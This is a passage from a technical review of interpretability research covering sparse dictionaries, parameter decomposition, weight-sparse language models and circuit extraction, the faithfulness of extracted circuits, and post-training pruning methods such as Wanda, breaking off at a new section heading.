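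*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the unit of description from a single dictionary direction to a block of directions that switch on together, so one concept can have several coordinates. For example, a block for a rabbit's face represents the nose and the eyes as different regions within the block. On the image model DINOv3, all three versions of the method needed fewer bits than autoencoders with single directions, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

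The formula for autoencoders suggests one reason for the saving. With 25,000 directions and 7 bits per value, three separate active units take about 65 bits to transmit. If the same directions form blocks of three, one active block takes about 34 bits, because the sender transmits one address instead of three. Blocks that are too large lose this advantage, since the sender has to transmit values for directions that the concept does not use.

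A short and accurate code can still be hard to interpret. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this problem for concepts that often occur together. If "cat" and "whiskers" always appear in the same images, a single unit for the pair can reconstruct both. An autoencoder with one concept per unit needs two active units, or it leaves out one concept and reconstructs the image less accurately. For a simplified model with perpendicular concept directions, they prove that whenever the best code with a given number of active units mixes concepts, any unmixed code that is at least as accurate needs more active units. They also found that a small autoencoder's features were nearly pure at the start of training and became mixed as its error fell.

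This is a serious objection to using description length alone, because the shortest code may save bits by merging concepts that a reader wants to keep separate. By contrast, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats description length as a formal objective and gives a condition under which reducing the complexity of the representation is guaranteed to improve the explanation. The theory covers how to divide a network into parts, but not how to describe the parts or check the descriptions.

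### Parameter decomposition

Autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition looks for a short description of the weights that do the computing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version. It writes the network's weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and trains the components to have three properties:

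- They are faithful, which here means that they add up to the original weights.
- They are minimal, so that a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- They are individually simple, so that each has weight matrices of low rank in as few layers as possible. A matrix of rank one responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. One component could hold all the weights involved. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that require this fact.

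For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to match the original output. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons.

Each component in this version takes up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses less memory by building components from subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained network that predicts which subcomponents are needed for a given input, and tests the predictions with random ablations.

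*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with 67 million weights. In its method, VPD, the predicting network assigns every subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be removed wholly or partly. Some multipliers are random, and an adversarial search picks others to damage the output most. One penalty keeps the values of g small. Another discourages subcomponents that are active on many tokens, because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated computations.

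The adversarial search rules out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have one component for every training example, each made to produce the right output for that example alone. It would need only one component per input but would reveal nothing about the network. It fails if any combination of the other components may be switched back on, because they interfere with the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues made up to eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the dictionaries of the activation-based methods they tested kept splitting into more features as they grew.

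The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. With all of them switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed ones, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So using about 2% of the subcomponents per token captures much of the model's behaviour but loses a substantial part of what it learned.

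The subcomponents that the method identifies as unnecessary are also not always safe to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ablations of these subcomponents and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical to the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They expect that much more robustness is possible, but they do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in practically unused circuits. They also acknowledge that rank and frequency of use are only proxies for how simple a subcomponent is, since nobody has a principled general measure.

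### Why a simple computation is not a ranking

The feature that a decision tree tests first is not necessarily the most important one. For example, a tree for y = a XOR b can test either a or b first. Both trees make the same predictions and use two tests for every input, so they have the same penalty.

The feature at the root of a decision tree can even be one of the least important. Suppose b and c are fair coin flips, s is 1 in 10% of cases, and all three are independent. Let y equal b when s is 0 and c when s is 1. The shortest tree tests s first and then either b or c, so it always takes two tests. Yet fixing s at its usual value of 0 makes only 5% of the answers wrong, while fixing b makes 45% wrong.

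Standard software for fitting trees, which Wu and colleagues use, would put b at the root here, and the resulting tree would need 2.1 tests on average. The software greedily chooses the test that best separates the answers at each step. Its root therefore tends to be the feature that predicts best alone, like the first feature on a lasso path, and the method has the same weakness when features interact or duplicate each other.

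A doctor who reviewed Wu and colleagues' regional trees asked whether oxygen could appear higher up, to make its effect on ventilation clearer. Trees that make the same predictions can order their splits differently, so a developer can sometimes move a variable up without changing the network.

DR-Net's rules have no order, and its penalty does not depend on how often each rule affects the decision. Two rules with two conditions each receive the same penalty, even if deleting one would change the decision for 30% of people and deleting the other would change it for 1%. The weights within a rule do not rank its conditions either, because a condition with a weight of 0.1 is just as necessary as one with a weight of 10.

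Parameter decomposition has the same limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their language model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". The model normally gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one rank-one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, and removing another lowered it to 0.243. Both subcomponents have the same rank, so only ablation revealed their difference in importance. Removing both lowered the probability to 0.046. This drop is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops, so their effects overlap.

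VPD's importance values do not rank subcomponents either, because they mostly sort them into needed and not needed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a network to predict, for each subcomponent, how detailed a description must be before it includes that subcomponent. A reader could then start with the few subcomponents that affect the output most and add others for a more accurate account. This would bring parameter decomposition closer to ranking subcomponents by importance, but it would need a new training objective besides the existing penalties.

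## Language models trained with few connections

Parameter decomposition searches a finished network for simple parts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models that end up with very few connections, so that a reader can trace a computation through the weights. They then extracted the small circuits that perform particular tasks and analyzed three of them by hand. A later replication found similarly small circuits but raised doubts about whether they always match what the full model does.

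### Keeping only the largest weights

These models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Feed-forward layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens. In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query by its own key and the key of each earlier token, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted average of those tokens' values to the current token's channels.

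Each training step has two parts:

1. Compute an ordinary update for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

If an update leaves four weights at 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02 and the matrix may keep only two, they become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. Unlike soft-thresholding, this step does not shrink the weights it keeps. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

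Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, except that each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working. The fraction starts at 1 and falls steadily to the model's target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The target is about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models and higher for others.

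The method therefore fixes the L0 count directly instead of penalizing it. Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language task. The gates gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity, and with a strong penalty they often switched off all the model's weights, which stopped it from learning.

With so few connections, a neuron can read from only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them. The models were trained on Python code generated by other OpenAI models, and most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues added one dense component, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to memorise common pairs of tokens.

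### Finding circuits with learned masks

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task requires closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Another requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They describe a circuit as nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one of the token's channels. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each task, they give every node i a trainable number τᵢ and keep the node only if τᵢ is positive. A discarded node stays in the network, but its activation is frozen at its average over ordinary training text. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the τᵢ to minimise

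task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Like the L0 penalty, this objective has no useful gradient, so training substitutes the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth version of the step from discarding to keeping. Afterwards, a search finds the number of nodes that just meets a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The results depend heavily on settings such as c, so an automatic tuner ran the procedure 256 times for each model and task.

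At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model, meaning an ordinary model with no limit on its weights. The choice to count edges may explain part of this gap, because any two nodes that could connect in a dense model almost always do. Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

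The masks divide nodes into kept and discarded, and the objective doesn't rank the kept nodes. The circuit for a strict target loss also doesn't have to contain the circuit for a looser one. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each node affects the task loss, and selected the nodes with the highest estimates. At every target loss, this method required much larger circuits than the learned masks did. The smallest set of nodes that can do a task is therefore not simply the nodes with the highest estimates, just as the best pair of features in the lasso example did not include the best single feature.

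### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main parts are two neurons in the first feed-forward layer and one attention head in a later layer.

The first neuron detects quotation marks and is positive on a token that opens a string with either a double or a single quote. The second neuron classifies the quote by being positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the last token attends to the opening quote, which has a large key. The head then copies the value from there. The model closes the string with a double quote if this value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

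As a made-up example, suppose there are ten tokens, and the query times the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at the other nine. The softmax gives the quote a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If the classifier is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 on all other tokens, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98.

Treating the query as a constant is a slight simplification. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all kinds of code, the model's average loss rose about a sixth as much as when they set the query to zero.

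The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit just by following the weights, without knowing the task. The other two circuits they studied would be harder to find this way. The main channels of one have 100 connections, and those of the other have 283, plus 1,217 more from parts the researchers left out of their description.

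The circuit with 283 connections determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the number of tokens grows, so two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail to recognise very long nested lists. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

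The successful predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because they concerned new inputs and held for the full model, not just the extracted circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity.

### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. A wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

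The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even custom hardware could not close it completely.

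They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the cost and this limit as open problems.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) make the activations sparse instead of the weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active on any token. Their circuits needed a median of 12 neurons, but each explains a single prediction, while Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. A dense model with an eighth as many neurons predicted text equally well.

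### Bridges to ordinary models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. They propose using sparse models to explain dense ones and have tried this on a small scale. They train a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" between corresponding layers. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back.

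Training makes the translations accurate and also tests them by combining the two models. It runs the dense model up to some layer, translates the activations, and runs the rest of the sparse model on them. It then does the same starting with the sparse model and finishing with the dense one. In both cases, the final predictions should match those of the dense model.

Researchers can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with a channel that indicates the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that began with a double quote and changed the channel to indicate a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also tested a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it shifted the dense model's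 output in the expected direction, but less strongly.

These are two hand-picked cases, so they show only that bridges can work. Changing a dense model's behaviour through a bridge also does not prove that the two models compute that behaviour the same way.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average activations is a weak test of faithfulness. If a node is really irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not harm performance. In early experiments, this stricter test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

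Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, examined the problem in detail. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple English stories, and extracted circuits for three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- choosing "him" or "her" when there are two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
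- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

The main result held on the first two tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not depend on counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests suggested that they can be unfaithful.

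The first used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which Drori made the correct next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A good model of English would not have learned this rule, yet the extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size gives some information. But a 30-node circuit on its own is weak evidence that the model performs a task.

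The second test compared attention patterns. When the full model predicts a pronoun, one attention head attends strongly to the name. The extracted circuit contains the same head but none of its queries or keys, so the head gives every token equal weight. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. In the ten-token example above, equal weights would reduce the head's output from 0.98 to 0.1 but leave its sign correct. A reader of this circuit would not learn that the full model has to attend selectively to the name.

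Third, some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. In a circuit for sentence endings, one node was negative on questions and close to zero otherwise, which helped the circuit predict the punctuation. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Drori found similar changes in two nodes from circuits for the two-name task.

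The last test used inputs slightly different from those used to extract the circuit. In the two-name task, every prompt used for extraction had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was correct on 81% of such prompts, so it must mainly follow the right rule. Drori extracted a circuit 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender, which showed that they followed the wrong rule. Which rule a run found depended on chance.

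### Are the most important nodes in the circuit?

In a footnote, Drori defines a node's importance as the increase in task loss when that node alone is ablated, and reports checking what fraction of the 20 or so most important nodes each circuit contained. All the circuits Drori checked scored poorly.

Drori doubts, however, that this is the right way to judge faithfulness. Whether Drori ablated nodes to zero or to their average, the important nodes missing from the circuits were often active on many tokens in no recognisable pattern. Drori suspects that these nodes serve a low-level function, much like a constant term, by keeping activations within the range that later layers normally receive.

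That may be right, but if a node had the same value on all text, replacing it with its average would change nothing. These nodes looked important when replaced by their averages, so their values must vary at least somewhat, if only between ordinary text and the prompts for the task. Whatever the nodes do, the smallest circuit for a task in these models is not a list of the most important nodes for that task.

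### Is the extraction method at fault?

Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed and that these results are little evidence of whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Drori may have made the problem worse by setting discarded nodes to zero throughout. This usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but Drori later wrote that averages might have produced more faithful circuits. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. One commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because averages had generally done so in their own experiments.

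Another possible cause is normalisation. Before each layer processes a token's list of numbers, transformers usually rescale the list to a standard size. Suppose that in the full model, the part of the list that favours the right answer has size 10 and everything else has size 50. The total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51, so the useful part makes up about 0.20 of the rescaled list. If a circuit reduces the two parts to 1 and 2, the useful part makes up about 0.45 of the rescaled list. The circuit has lost nine tenths of the useful part but favours the right answer more strongly.

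Drori confirmed that extraction shrinks the list before the final rescaling. Circuits forced to use the full model's scaling factors were much larger. This constraint helped circuits from one model generalise correctly to names of the same gender but made circuits from a smaller model worse at this, so normalisation is not the whole explanation.

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggests, as a more general cause, that removing many nodes at once can reveal effects that normally cancel out. Suppose one node raises the score of "when" by 4 after a female name and another lowers it by 4. These effects cancel in the full model, but a mask that removes the second node leaves a circuit that appears to follow the nonsense rule. This could also help explain Drori's footnote. Ablating the second node alone would change the score by 4 and make the node look important, although the smallest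 circuit omits it.

The commenter proposes using an adversarial search, like the one in Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition, to choose which discarded nodes to remove and which to leave in place. In the example, the search would leave the second node in place and the circuit would fail. Choosing the nodes at random is a weaker test. The commenter's team makes the search use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs so that it can't exploit random noise.

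The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models came from the extraction method that Drori criticises, and Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a method that produces faithful circuits. The evidence for the bracket-counting circuit is stronger, since the circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Other methods of finding circuits can also produce unfaithful ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a method that replaces a network's layers with sparse approximations. In a small logical network whose workings were known, the method could represent a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs.

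### When a single weight matters

Researchers can also study a sparse model without extracting circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

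To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applies. Let L₀ be the original model's loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_r the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_r − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. They also calculated the recovery from restoring the weight everywhere else, which should be close to 0. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. For a rule that picks tokens at random, the first recovery would typically be no more than 0.5, so the rule should not pass.

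They tested samples of non-zero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. Two were sparse, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. The other two were Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model that researchers often use for comparison. The table shows the percentage of weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only rules that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

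| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse models did better in every column, and the relative gap was larger on the strictest test. The percentages are less certain, because they changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns.

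The rules can show more detail than the activation of a whole neuron. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and separate weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. No rule that used only the current token could explain another weight, from the circuit for closing strings, because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. When the rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

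The study also found that removing a single surviving weight raised the loss by more than 0.001 in some cases and by less than 0.000001 in others. A neuron in Drori's sparse model that detects verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 non-zero input weights, but 66 of them had no measurable effect on the test text. All 86 count equally toward L0. Training kept them because they were large compared with other weights in the same matrix, but a relatively large weight does not necessarily affect the model's predictions.

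Weights with large effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 had a reliable rule. Dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, perhaps because they spread each computation over more connections. Even among weights with effects of similar size, those in the sparse models were easier to explain, so effect size does not fully account for the gap.

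Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Removing weights one at a time can also miss weights that substitute for each other, because the model may still work without either one but not without both.

### The aim of a complete explanation

Other researchers question whether models need special training to become readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are now understandable even in very large models. If he is right, sparse training would solve a smaller problem than Gao and colleagues believed.

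Some of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced such a change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, that Anthropic's team now gives more weight to work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

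## Removing weights after training

Sparse training takes so much compute that many people would rather prune a finished model, which means deleting most of its weights. Pruning methods give every weight an importance score, which produces a kind of ranking, but they use it only to decide which weights to delete. The main study of whether pruning also simplifies a network's decisions looked at image classifiers and found that it does not.

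### Magnitude pruning

The simplest method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) set out the modern procedure in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, aiming to save memory and energy. They train a network, delete every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold, retrain the remaining weights, and repeat. Each layer's threshold is a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of its weights.

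Repeated rounds of deleting weights and retraining reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Deleting the weights in a single round before retraining allowed only a five-fold reduction. One likely reason is that retraining changes which weights can be removed without reducing accuracy, so the scores from the first round become outdated.

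An L1 penalty during the first training phase gave better accuracy immediately after pruning than a penalty on squared weights, because it had pushed more weights close to zero. After retraining, however, the penalty on squared weights gave better results.

### Wanda

Weight size is a poor score when inputs differ in scale, as in the earlier model y = 0.5a′ + b. In large language models, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input j to output i as

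Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron computes 0.1x₁ + 2x₂, and the two inputs have norms of 100 and 1. The scores are 10 and 2, so Wanda deletes the second weight, while magnitude pruning would delete the first.

The square of this score is the squared error that deleting the weight adds to output i, summed over the sample. Wanda therefore measures a real ablation effect, but only on one neuron's output and for one deletion at a time. A neuron might compute x − x′ + 0.5z, where x and x′ are identical, z is uncorrelated with them, and every input has a norm of 10. Its weights then score 10, 10 and 5. To delete two weights, Wanda removes the one on z and one of the others, which causes a squared error of 125. Deleting the weights on x and x′ would cause no error, because those two terms cancel.

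Wanda also compares scores only among weights that feed the same output, so a weight it keeps can have a lower score than one it deletes. If one output's weights score 10, 8, 6 and 4, and another's score 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, deleting half of each removes the weights that score 6 and 4 but keeps those that score 3 and 2. The published code sorts the scores for each output, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and returns the weights without their scores.

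Saving the scores would not fully solve this. Wanda prunes the layers from first to last, and it scores each layer using activations from the layers it has already pruned. Pruning more heavily changes those activations and therefore the scores of later layers. As a result, Wanda may keep some weights at 70% sparsity that it deletes at 50%.

Wanda works well as a compression method at moderate sparsity. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for text prediction where lower is better, on the language model LLaMA-7B. The original model scored 5.68. With half its weights deleted and no retraining, it scored 7.26 using Wanda and 17.29 using magnitude pruning. At 70% sparsity, the perplexity with Wanda rose to 84.5.

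### A controlled test on image classifiers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning makes a vision transformer easier to understand. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, to 70% and 90% sparsity. Training the pruned models for two more passes through the data, on either the correct labels or the original model's predictions, recovered some accuracy.

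The extra training can change a model by itself, so Zhang also gave it to an unpruned copy. Zhang scored how well the neurons most relevant to a class separate its images from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 for the original model, 0.791 for a Wanda-pruned model and 0.773 for the unpruned copy after the same training, so the training accounts for the whole drop. In 10 of 14 comparisons involving neurons, sparse autoencoder features and maps of important pixels, extra training had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%.

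Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang used an algorithm to divide the units of each feed-forward block into 12 groups with few strong connections between them. The modularity gap measures how much less connection weight crosses between groups than in copies with shuffled weights. It was 0.27 in both the original model and its retrained copy. Pruning with Wanda raised it to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. When the shuffled copies kept the same zeros, the gap at 70% was only 0.33, so much of this structure lies in the positions of the deleted weights.

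To see whether decisions also became simpler, Zhang extracted class circuits, each of which reproduces the model's decision on whether an image belongs to one class, such as "American alligator". The model has 74,160 nodes, including neurons and the queries, keys and values of its attention heads. Zhang found the circuits with learned masks, as Gao and colleagues did, but changed the procedure to avoid some of the problems Drori had reported:

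- **The target is the model's own decision.** Circuits trained on labels can follow rules the model does not use. Given labels that sent images of an unrelated class to the target class, such circuits learned the false rule with 92.9% accuracy.
- **A clamp limits normalisation.** Each normalisation step divides by the circuit's own scale or the full model's scale on the same image, whichever is larger. In the earlier example of a list whose useful part shrank from 10 to 1, the circuit would have to divide by the original 51, so that part would fall from 0.20 to 0.02 instead of rising to 0.45.
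- **The circuits have matched fidelity.** A circuit can be smaller simply because it reproduces its model less well. For each class, Zhang therefore trimmed all the circuits to the fidelity of the least faithful one.

The measure of fidelity is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model assigns 20% of images to a class and a circuit assigns none, the two agree on 80% of images, but κ is 0. Raw agreement would make such a circuit look good, especially for heavily pruned models that rarely predict the class.

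At matched fidelity, circuits in the original model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits of four Wanda-pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison, extra training alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits most, by 2.12 points. After pruning, the core of nodes shared by circuits for different classes was at least as large as before.

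These increases are small, but deleting most of the weights did not produce the large reduction one might expect. The pruned circuits look much smaller when measured by number of weights, with about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the model. They still contained about 24% to 25% of the surviving weights, compared with 22.8% in the original model.

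The difference appears small, but its direction is less certain. Without the clamp, circuits from the pruned models looked slightly smaller on 20 classes, although the difference could have been zero. Pruned models are more fragile. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, models at 70% sparsity kept about half, and models at 90% kept almost none. This fragility could enlarge their circuits, because extraction fixes nodes in the same way. Replacing discarded activations with values from other images removed the clear difference at 90% sparsity but not at 70%.

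### Restoring the deleted weights

A set of 11,000 nodes is far too large for a person to read, and two extractions from the same model shared only about 65% of the nodes that appeared in either. Zhang therefore used pruning to test whether the circuits capture anything specific to their classes.

For this test, Zhang pruned the model to 70% sparsity without extra training, so that all the damage came from the deleted weights. For each class in turn, Zhang restored a random sample of deleted weights that connect two nodes in the original model's circuit for that class. These made up about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks.

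Restoring pruned weights in each class's circuit undid 93% of the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities with Wanda and 81% with magnitude pruning. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%, as did restoring nearly as many weights with similar pruning scores from outside the circuit. For the American alligator class, Wanda lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in its circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. The circuits therefore locate connections that their classes depend on.

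The circuits located these connections better than scores for individual weights did. Zhang scored each deleted weight for each class with five formulas, including a version of Wanda that used only images of that class. Restoring the weights with the highest scores undid at most 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from the circuits undid 95% and 82%. But a circuit does not rank its own weights, and the test did not require a ranking because it sampled them at random.

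### Why models trained sparse give smaller circuits

The study in which Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits differs from Zhang's in several ways at once:

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| When the weights become sparse | During training | After training |
| Share of weights removed | Up to about 99.9% | 70% or 90% |
| Task | Choose between two continuations of Python code | Decide whether a photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes |
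| What they count | Edges | Nodes |
| Circuits compared with a dense model | About 16 times smaller | Slightly larger |

The way of counting explains part of the contrast but probably not all of it, because Drori's sparse models mostly had smaller circuits even when counted in nodes. The task may matter too, since recognising an alligator probably requires more of a network than matching a quotation mark. The effect of the amount of sparsity is hard to test separately. Pruning to 90% already lowered the accuracy of Zhang's models by about 20 percentage points, so pruning to 99.9% would probably leave no useful decisions to study.

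Zhang suggests that timing matters because a model trained with few connections can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a model that learned without that limit. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

Timing alone cannot be the explanation, however. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also start from a finished model and obtain small circuits. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

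W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues fit the matrices so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations. In models of up to 27 billion weights, the resulting circuits generally needed fewer units and connections than circuits from other decomposition methods whose replacements predicted text equally well. Dense factorisations did not give the same advantage, so the sparsity of A and B matters.

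Pruning keeps the original neurons, even if one neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. Factorisation can give those computations separate units. Sparsity alone provides these units without ranking them. To choose a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked ones.

### Saliency maps after pruning

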